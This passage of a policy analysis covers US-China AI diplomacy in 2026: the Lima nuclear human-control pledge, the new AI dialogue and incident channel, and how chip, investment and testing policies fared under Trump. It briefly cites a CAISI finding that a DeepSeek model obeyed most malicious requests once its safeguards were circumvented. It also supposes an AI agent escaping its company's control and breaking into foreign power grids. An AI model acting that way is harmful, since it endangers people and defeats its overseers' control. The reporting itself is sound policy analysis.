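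The closest thing to a reaffirmation came in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A nuclear strike would obviously count as one, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, so strictly speaking the Lima understanding has not been explicitly reaffirmed.

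### Already wanted, or never tested?

The promise may have survived because each government already wanted to keep it. MacCarthy and Schonander's argument that Lima was really two parallel unilateral commitments looks stronger after two years. The American rule came before Lima, and the 2026 wording derives from the 2022 review. If Biden and Xi had never discussed the matter, the Trump administration's national report would probably read much the same.

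Statements from other governments also support this. The Arms Control Association lists statements in favour of human control from Russia, India and Pakistan, which took no part in the Lima understanding. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. Leaders of nuclear-armed countries have little reason to give a machine control of their nuclear weapons, whoever leads other countries.

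The argument is weaker for China. Beijing had avoided a direct statement before Lima, and the Lima sentence is still clearer than the quoted part of its white paper. American pressure may have changed only what China was willing to say, or it may have settled a question that Chinese officials had left open. It is hard to tell which without knowing what Chinese policy was before November 2024.

The other reading is that the promise has never been tested, because nobody defined it or checked whether it was kept. The Arms Control Association says that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. As of July 2026, it knew of no active discussions between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. The promise therefore also does poorly on the channel test, although it never included a channel.

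Even "human in the loop" is less precise than it sounds. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition covers weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. (If the human is only "on the loop", the weapon can start an attack without approval, but the human can stop it.) That definition works reasonably well for firing a missile but is much less help when AI is used to inform a president. An analyst who checks every AI warning against the raw data is in the loop, but arguably so is one who just forwards the warning.

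Governments raised this problem during the UN debate. India's delegate said humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons, but India abstained on the resolution, partly because countries lack a common understanding of the concepts. Switzerland voted for it but complained that the text did not deal with the specifics of human control in the nuclear field.

Because the Lima promise does not define its terms, neither country could accuse the other of breaking it unless a launch were almost fully automatic. According to RSIS, both countries have been exploring AI in their nuclear command systems. Either could automate much of the command process without breaking the promise as worded. Secrecy already made the conduct test hard to apply, and the lack of definitions makes it harder.

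Both readings are probably right. The policy survived because it served the governments' own interests, and the Lima sentence is so narrow that its survival is weak evidence about whether understandings between presidents last. A real test would come only if one government wanted to do something the promise forbids, and then either held back or did it anyway. There is no public sign that this has happened.

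The wider American rule may be harder to preserve. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on using nuclear weapons to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Officials will have to decide whether the promise of a human in the loop applies unchanged to those plans. If they drop it, section 1638 would still support human action in carrying out a president's order, but its principle would not cover the warnings and analysis that lead to the order.

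## Why did the talks return in 2026, and what did Trump and Xi agree?

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US seems to have wanted the talks mainly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed American officials that spring. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two leaders added a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and in Shenzhen in November they discussed guardrails and military AI. The two governments have published matching statements on only the dialogue and the incident channel. Everything else is based on statements by one government or one official.

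### Beijing: China makes the announcement

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). On 19 May a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the two presidents had agreed to pursue talks on AI. Guo said they had held constructive discussions and agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments. The White House had not formally announced such a dialogue when Geopolitechs reported his answer. Two days earlier, it had published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit under a title about historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

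The American confirmation came in television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Fox News asked Trump whether he and Xi had agreed on any guardrails. He said they had talked about it and that "we want to have some guardrails", but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while the two countries were competing. He spent much of the answer on how far ahead America was. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and that they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the models away from non-state actors, which would include terrorists and criminals.

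On paper, this was less than Biden got at Woodside, where both governments at least mentioned the talks in their readouts.

### What changed in Washington

The best first-hand evidence about Mythos comes from the same CNBC interview. Bessent called the model a "step function jump", meaning a sudden leap in ability, and expected OpenAI and Google to make similar leaps within months. He then turned to the talks with China, where he wanted to discuss how to keep such models from non-state actors. A model that is very good at hacking would make that worry urgent, but Bessent didn't say that Mythos had led to the talks.

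The administration had warned of such models in its action plan of July 2025, and by May 2026 an American company had built one. Bessent thought China's AI industry was substantially behind America's but "very advanced", which implies that Chinese companies would soon have a similar model. He praised American developers for cooperating voluntarily with the government, but Washington has no such arrangement with Chinese developers. If criminals could get the same abilities from a Chinese model, American precautions would do much less good.

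According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators instead attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The partnerships can't explain why Washington changed its mind, because Bessent had said in May, two months before the conference, that the two countries would start talking. They may have made Washington keener by the summer.

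Another reason American officials wanted talks was to protect the American lead in AI by stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. In a White House memo shortly before the Beijing summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal the most advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). By July the expected agenda for Xi's visit included intellectual property as well as the risks of the most powerful models.

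Better relations made AI talks easier but were not enough on their own, since the trade deal in Busan had not led to any. Mythos was the most obvious change in AI since then.

Trump seems to have changed his mind less than his officials did. After the White House summit in September, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described him as resisting curbs while Xi urged safeguards. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His policy is still AI dominance, though it allows talks about accidents and criminals.

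### The trade negotiators take over

Bessent was already negotiating with Beijing on trade, and AI became part of those negotiations. He and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York the weekend before Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

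The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side at the 2024 talks in Geneva, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The foreign ministry may no longer be in charge. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. That would be an odd answer if the ministry was organising the meeting.

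Using the trade channel was practical because Bessent and He were already meeting and both had access to their presidents. The Chinese readouts list He among the officials at the leaders' talks in Washington and again in Shenzhen. The two sides could discuss a warning line without first rebuilding the Geneva delegations.

However, neither man specialises in AI safety, and both work mainly on tariffs. The dispute over chips had already hindered the Geneva talks, and trade negotiators are even more likely to treat AI safety as something to exchange for other concessions. There is no public sign of such an exchange so far. The leaders still discussed AI in Shenzhen even though the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

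### Washington: two matching texts

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. In the Chinese readout, Li and Yan's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi says the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and should not guard against each other. He says they can continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse. Trump replies that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Beijing wrote this summary, so it may make Trump sound more willing than he was.

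The White House published its list of outcomes late on Friday 25 September, in another *Fact Sheet* (2026). Beijing published its version on Saturday, in a one-page foreign ministry statement and in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American wording below is the fact sheet's, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

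| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agreed to establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "to be held in November" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

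These 2026 texts match far more closely than the Woodside readouts, in which only the Americans mentioned risk. Both governments describe the subject of the dialogue in almost the same words, which suggests that negotiators agreed on the wording beforehand. Risks and benefits are now official topics for both sides, and the inclusion of benefits allows Beijing to bring up chips again.

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese kept writing "artificial intelligence". Beijing's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's choice of words and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed an order to replace the term, which the White House announced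 as the start of an era.

The Americans now apply the term "superintelligence" to AI generally, although researchers usually use it for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Both governments are therefore probably describing the same talks, despite the American name "SI Dialogue".

The presidents created more formal institutions for trade than for AI. During the same visit they started a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which they had chartered in May, and the Board of Trade launched a working group on access to agricultural markets. The Chinese foreign ministry also reported plans for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments named the AI dialogue and set a month for it, but neither announced who would lead it.

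### An alert system without a threshold

Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison is fair in one respect, since such a line lets two governments talk quickly in a crisis without limiting what either may build.

Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Stan points out that the fact sheet does not explain what would count as one, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. The United States proposed a national security threshold, which is the closest thing to a definition, but there is no sign that Beijing accepted it. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements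 still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Bessent has at least explained the purpose. He wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, and the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an American company lost control of an AI agent and the agent broke into Chinese power companies, Beijing might think the American government had attacked it. A quick warning could prevent that mistake if Beijing believed it.

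Other cases would be harder. If thieves copied a powerful Chinese model, a warning would help the United States prepare but would also embarrass Beijing and reveal something about the model. If testers found a dangerous ability before anyone had used it, a government might reasonably decide that there was no incident to report yet. Without an agreed threshold, each government decides for itself whether to send an alert. Months without an alert could then mean that there were no serious incidents, or that neither government wanted to report one.

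### Shenzhen: guardrails in conversation

Bessent raised expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that the coming summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods for testing models before their release would be a real addition because it is technical work that agencies could do regularly. He did not promise to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

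Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Chinese readout, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI's security risks and for always keeping AI under human control. Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as a field for more cooperation. Beijing's September readout had attributed the term "artificial intelligence" to him. The November readout doesn't mention the dialogue, the incident channel, model testing or military decisions. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for the whole relationship, which could cover AI.

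Trump went further the next day, saying at a White House press conference that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). He gave no details of those rules in the remarks that Sputnik quoted. A day earlier he had rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are consistent if he wants a deal only with China, but what he wants in that deal is unknown.

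Bessent gave the most specific account, speaking on CNBC the same day as Trump's press conference. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not "be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). According to AsiaOne, he counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

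Bessent's statement combines a stricter rule, that humans must be involved in any military decision, with a looser one, that AI may not act alone in major actions. A government could let a drone choose a single target by itself under the looser rule, but not under the stricter one. Bessent did not define "involved" or "major". More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

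Xi's statement about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but it concerns AI in general and contains no commitment about weapons. Neither government appears to have published the military agreement in writing, so for now the only source for it is one American official's account of a conversation.

### Did the November round take place?

There is no public sign that the dialogue had met by early December. Neither government appears to have reported a session, named its delegates or published a summary, although both did so within a day or so of the Geneva talks.

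Whether the deadline was met depends partly on what counts as a round. The Korea Times took the White House's "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading the deadline was met, since Trump and Xi did talk about AI there. But the Chinese foreign ministry's statement, as ABC News summarised it, provided for a dialogue specifically on AI, and a few minutes in a meeting about trade, Taiwan and drugs would hardly qualify. Officials could also have met in Shenzhen without publicity, but that seems less likely because both governments had announced the date in advance and had good reason to show they had kept it.

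If the dialogue misses the agreed month, that would be a poor start, since the date was the only part of the September agreement that outsiders could easily check. But a delay would not prove that the dialogue had failed.

### What is on paper

| Point | Who has stated it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (Beijing, May) | Chinese foreign ministry; Trump and Bessent in interviews | A Chinese announcement and American remarks |
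| Dialogue on risks and benefits (Washington, September) | Both governments | Parallel texts |
| Incident channel (Washington, September) | Both governments | Parallel texts |
| The name "super intelligence" (Washington, September) | White House | American text only |
| AI under human control (Washington and Shenzhen) | Xi | Remarks in Chinese readouts |
| Joint safety rules for AI (Shenzhen, November) | Trump | Remarks to the press |
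| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen, November) | Bessent | Remarks in an interview |

None of these points appears to be in a joint text. The September items are the firmest, and they concern procedure. The agreements that would restrict what either country does with AI have the weakest record.

### Is it worth much?

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thinks the September package matters because it did not rely only on the two presidents getting along. Wang told the Associated Press that the package's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested "an effort to make that stability more durable and institutionalized". In May, Fudan University had credited the Beijing summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

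Specialists in the United States were more doubtful. In a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, they discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels announced in May. Within the administration, Kratsios wanted to limit the scope of the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". On 28 September Guo Jiakun said that Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, but he also promised to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ*).

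The two governments can still warn each other about accidents despite that disagreement, but it limits how far the dialogue can go. Beijing would like any bilateral rules to contribute to international ones, and Washington has already ruled that out.

The doubters have the stronger argument so far. Wang is right that working-level contacts would make the arrangement more durable, but in early December the contacts on AI were still mostly a plan. The case for optimism will be much stronger if officials start exchanging test methods or if one government sends the other an alert.

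### Revival or fresh start?

Trump and Xi presented their AI dialogue as a fresh start. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, and Bessent called it new. Neither the September outcome texts nor the Chinese readouts of the Washington and Shenzhen talks mention Woodside, Geneva or Lima. It isn't surprising that Trump gave Biden no credit, but Beijing's omission is more interesting because China had explicitly recommitted in Geneva to what the leaders agreed in San Francisco. In 2026 it instead tied the AI talks to "constructive strategic stability", the new phrase that Xi and Trump had adopted for the whole relationship.

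However, Xi said in September that the two sides could "continue" their dialogue on AI, and both governments referred to the "next" meeting of a body they had only just created. These words may allude to Geneva, or just as easily to the exchanges between Bessent and He a few days earlier.

The substance is much closer to the original. At Woodside, the two countries promised government talks on AI, and they have agreed to hold them again. Sullivan shares Bessent's worry about non-state actors and gives it as a reason for talking to Beijing. China's purpose also seems steady. Geopolitechs observed that in 2024 Beijing treated the AI talks, like earlier talks on climate, partly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington. Guo gave a similar reason in September 2026.

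There is little basis for saying that the Woodside understanding survived. Nobody in Washington seems to have felt bound by it, and the talks resumed after a new danger made them useful. That danger would probably have led to some kind of talks even if Biden and Xi had never discussed AI. The earlier round may have made it easier to know what to ask for, but there is no direct evidence that Bessent's team drew on it.

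The 2026 meetings did even less for the Lima understanding. Xi spoke of human control in both Washington and Shenzhen and could easily have extended the point to nuclear weapons, but neither president is on record as having done so. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also announced an agreement on nuclear risks after a three-way meeting on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). If that agreement covers AI, it could matter more for the Lima understanding than anything Trump and Xi agreed alone, because Russia's opposition may have helped to delay that understanding.

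## What in US policy on Chinese AI stayed the same from Biden to Trump?

Most of the measures that hold back China's AI industry stayed. Trump kept the core of Biden's controls on chip exports, although he loosened them for one important chip. He kept the limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which Congress then wrote into law. He also kept the government's model-testing body, under a new name, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The main things that ended were Biden's main order on AI safety, his plan for rationing chips worldwide, and the talks with Beijing.

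The legal form of Biden's policies is a poor guide to which ones survived. Biden signed two executive orders on technology in 2023, and Trump could have revoked either with a signature. He left the August order, which restricted investment in China, in force, but revoked the October order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

### The chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. A year later it tightened the limits to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had designed to fall just below them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Just Security expected the extension to make China's most advanced chips much more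 expensive to produce.

Trump kept the principle behind the export controls he inherited from Biden. The United States still bans sales of its best AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

In an interview with The Wire China in early 2026, Jake Sullivan credited the first Trump administration with pioneering the policy of restricting China's access to chip technology, by blocking China from buying the Dutch machines that make the most advanced chips. Biden's officials then "built it out into a full strategy". Sullivan therefore expected Trump to sustain the controls and refine them as the technology developed. He said it came as "somewhat of a surprise" that the second Trump administration "moved in the other direction".

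For a few months in 2025, Trump was stricter than Biden on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made to comply with Biden's rules. In April his administration required a licence for the chip, which stopped sales to China. It allowed sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.

The H200 is much more powerful, so allowing its sale was a larger concession. In December 2025, after his summit with Xi in Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS changed its rules to review applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Sullivan told The Wire China that Biden's policy would not have allowed the sale, because the chip helps with China's biggest problem in advanced AI, a shortage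 of computing power.

Trump had made a similar deal in 2018, when he lifted a seven-year ban on American companies selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in exchange for concessions that included a $1.4 billion fine. The ban could have crippled ZTE. During the transition, Just Security cited the case as a sign that Trump might bargain over AI too. That proved more accurate than Sullivan's expectation, at least for the first year.

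Beijing then held up the chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) wrote that month that Beijing was preparing to let in a limited number to ease a bottleneck in training AI models, while it kept working towards self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. China issued its own import licences case by case, and each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

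Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in mid-November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also cites a Reuters estimate that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. So the most important reversal of Biden's chip policy is still in the regulations, but by late 2026 it was producing no new shipments.

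### A rule that nobody enforced, and an opinion that lasted 17 years

Biden's last big chip measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, did not survive the change of administration. BIS issued it in January 2025, days before Biden left office. It would have sorted all countries into tiers for buying advanced chips and put export controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the rule.

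But BIS did not repeal the rule then. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, companies spent the next 18 months unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, including the controls on model weights. It kept an exception for some chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule covering foreign-made chips produced with American technology.

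The Trump administration kept the 2022 controls but dropped the diffusion rule, probably because the two had different targets. Both were regulations under the same export law, so their legal form cannot explain the difference. The 2022 controls targeted China, which few people in Washington wanted to defend. The diffusion rule would have restricted sales to friendly countries, where an administration committed to AI dominance wanted American companies to sell more. The rule was also so new that dropping it disrupted very little.

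In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a third country, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Advisory opinions are among the weakest forms of official policy, but this one lasted nearly 18 years, through several presidencies, probably because cloud companies profited from it and few officials saw rented computing as a danger until AI made it one.

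BIS narrowed that opening in the same November 2026 rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers might pass them on to China. Many American-owned customers are exempt. The Trump administration has therefore taken up some of Biden's worry about third countries, in a narrower form.

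Sullivan gave his interview before this rule appeared. The administration has since extended the controls as the technology changed, roughly as he had expected. He correctly predicted that the system would last but misjudged how strictly Trump would restrict particular chips.

A control can stay in place through two presidencies and still be much less strict in practice if it is poorly enforced. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. Diplomacy may also have weakened enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company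 that investigators suspect of diverting chips. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported.

### Investment: from an order to a statute

The limits on investment carried over most smoothly from Biden to Trump. On 9 August 2023, Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The Treasury's regulations, which ban the riskiest deals and require investors to report some others, took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Biden left office.

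Trump kept Biden's late rule limiting US investment in Chinese AI, though he might have been expected to scrap it. His policy memorandum of February 2025 left the limits in place and said his administration would consider widening them. In December 2025 Congress wrote a similar programme into the annual defence authorisation act. The statute also covers supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, and gives the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations. A later president could still narrow the programme through those regulations, but only Congress can repeal it.

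The statute came almost eleven months after Trump took office, so it did not protect the investment limits from him. Congress was able to pass it because both parties already wanted it. So far, the limits have gained a stronger legal basis because they survived, though the statute could matter more under the next president.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, following Biden's AI order. No statute created it, and Trump revoked the order, so in theory it was one of the easiest parts of Biden's policy to abolish. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to pay more attention to national security and foreign AI.

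Testing Chinese models became a visible part of CAISI's work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. CAISI found them weaker and less secure than the American models it used for comparison. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The finding is useful to anyone considering DeepSeek, but the administration could also use it to sell American AI.

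CAISI's basic method did not change much. It still relies on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release. According to the Asia Society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, and it has more experience with such evaluations than any other part of the government. The companies' cooperation and its own staff made it useful independently of Biden's order. But its weak legal position has left it exposed to political pressure, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for a while.

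An even less formal effort at the Energy Department began under Biden and continued under Trump. Since April 2024, the department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models, in a top-secret setting, for knowledge that could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. The Asia Society thinks this expertise could be useful in talks with China, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to get such knowledge.

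### Testing returns in the June 2026 order

Biden's AI order required companies building the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order. On 2 June 2026, after Mythos had alarmed his officials, he signed an order that brought back part of the idea but made it voluntary.

The order sets up a classified test of how well a model can find software flaws and attack computer systems. National security agencies run the process with CAISI. A model that is capable enough counts as a "covered frontier model", and the government encourages its developer to provide access for up to 30 days before release. The developer can refuse, but some people in the industry fear this is the start of a licensing system, according to the Asia Society.

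This can hardly be called continuity. The government dropped the Biden-era reporting requirement and, over 16 months later, adopted a voluntary process for a narrower set of dangers. The AI talks similarly lapsed and later resumed.

The new order helps the talks by giving American officials a process of their own to describe to Beijing, which they lacked in 2025. But the benchmark is secret, because publishing it could reveal what the United States knows about cyberattacks. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to share testing methods, and the benchmark would be one of the hardest to share.

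The Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export control law in 2026 to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5, in case adversaries found ways around its safeguards. The Trump administration thus restricted foreigners' access to an American model while leaving its safety testing voluntary.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons predates all of these measures. The Obama administration issued it in 2012, Trump's first administration kept it, and Biden's Pentagon updated it in January 2023. The 2023 version was still in force a year into Trump's second term.

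The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves if they pass tests and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. This flexibility probably helps explain why the directive has lasted, since no administration has had to give up a weapon it badly wanted.

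A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, although since December 2023 the law has required the Pentagon to report any changes. The directive is separate from the rule on nuclear weapons, and China had no part in it. If the agreement that Bessent said Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen calls for human involvement in every military decision that AI makes, the United States has promised more than the directive requires. If the agreement covers only "major" actions, the Pentagon may not need to change anything.

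### Legal basis and survival

| Policy | Legal basis when Trump took office | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Regulation | Core kept; H200 sales allowed from January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Regulation | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| No controls on rented computing power | Advisory opinion | Lasted from 2009 to November 2026 |
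| Investment limits | Executive order and regulation | Kept, then written into statute in December 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | Kept as CAISI |
| Testing models for nuclear risks | Staff practice | Continued |
| Autonomy in weapons | Pentagon directive | Kept |
| Duty to report safety tests | Executive order, using powers from an older statute | Ended in January 2025; a voluntary process followed in June 2026 |

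The regulations had more legal force than the advisory opinion and the staff practice but did not last any better, partly because most of these measures rest on statutes that leave the choices to the president. The export control law that Trump signed in 2018 lets the government restrict chips without specifying which ones, so he could allow the H200 and ban better chips under the same law.

A policy's legal form seems to affect how it ends. The diffusion rule took 18 months to remove formally, while an executive order can be revoked in a day. The effect is modest, and the comparison lacks the most informative case, a policy required by statute, because no statute required any of these policies when Trump took office.

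Congress may soon write chip restrictions into law, as members of both parties want to include them in the next defence bill. According to Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would require tracking of chips. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to tighten controls on chip-making equipment. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst, told the newspaper that the defence bill "could turn temporary political positions into lasting legal requirements". Much the same had already happened to the investment limits.

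### Why the competitive policies lasted

Domestic politics explains much of the continuity. Both parties worry about China's access to American technology, so loosening controls hurts a president politically. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Few members of Congress were calling for another US–China meeting in Geneva.

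The competitive policies also have permanent staff. BIS employees process chip licences every week, and companies have lawyers who check what they may sell. The controls continue if the president does nothing, whereas the AI talks stopped.

Competition alone doesn't explain which policies survived. Trump relaxed export controls on the H200 chip, which were among the most competitive US policies, and he kept the human-in-the-loop rule for nuclear weapons, which has little to do with the AI race. Policies may have been more likely to survive if the United States could carry them out by itself. Washington can limit investment, test models and keep humans in charge of its weapons without Beijing's consent, but it can't hold talks alone. Almost all of the cooperative part of Biden's China policy needed Beijing's participation, so it was the most exposed when interest in Washington faded.

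### What this means for Beijing

Chinese officials have faced much the same American technology policy for four years, under both Biden and Trump. They raised it at Woodside and again in Geneva, where the Biden team refused to trade chips for safety commitments. In November 2026, when asked about new American restrictions, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to the "abuse of export control measures" and urged both countries to deliver on their presidents' common understandings, Global Times reported. From Beijing's point of view, it makes little sense for Washington to ask for trust on AI while trying to keep China behind in AI.

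AI talks and chip controls are more closely linked within the Trump administration than they were under Biden. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury had also negotiated the AI dialogue. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Treasury can now offer Beijing a meeting about AI risks and tighten China's access to AI chips in the same week, and could in principle trade one for the other.

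The H200 episode suggests that American negotiators might find it hard to get AI safety commitments from China in exchange for a few more chip licences. China obtained permission to buy the H200 after a trade summit, apparently without promising anything on AI safety, and then restricted the imports itself. Beijing may care more about ending the controls on principle, or about getting better chips, than about buying the H200.

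The controls also hinder technical work between the two countries. According to the Asia Society, Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess its safety properly, but Washington can easily see that request as an attempt to obtain American technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a likely Chinese participant, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025. CAISI is the US agency best qualified to discuss testing with the Chinese, but it also publishes unflattering reports on their models, which makes those discussions harder.

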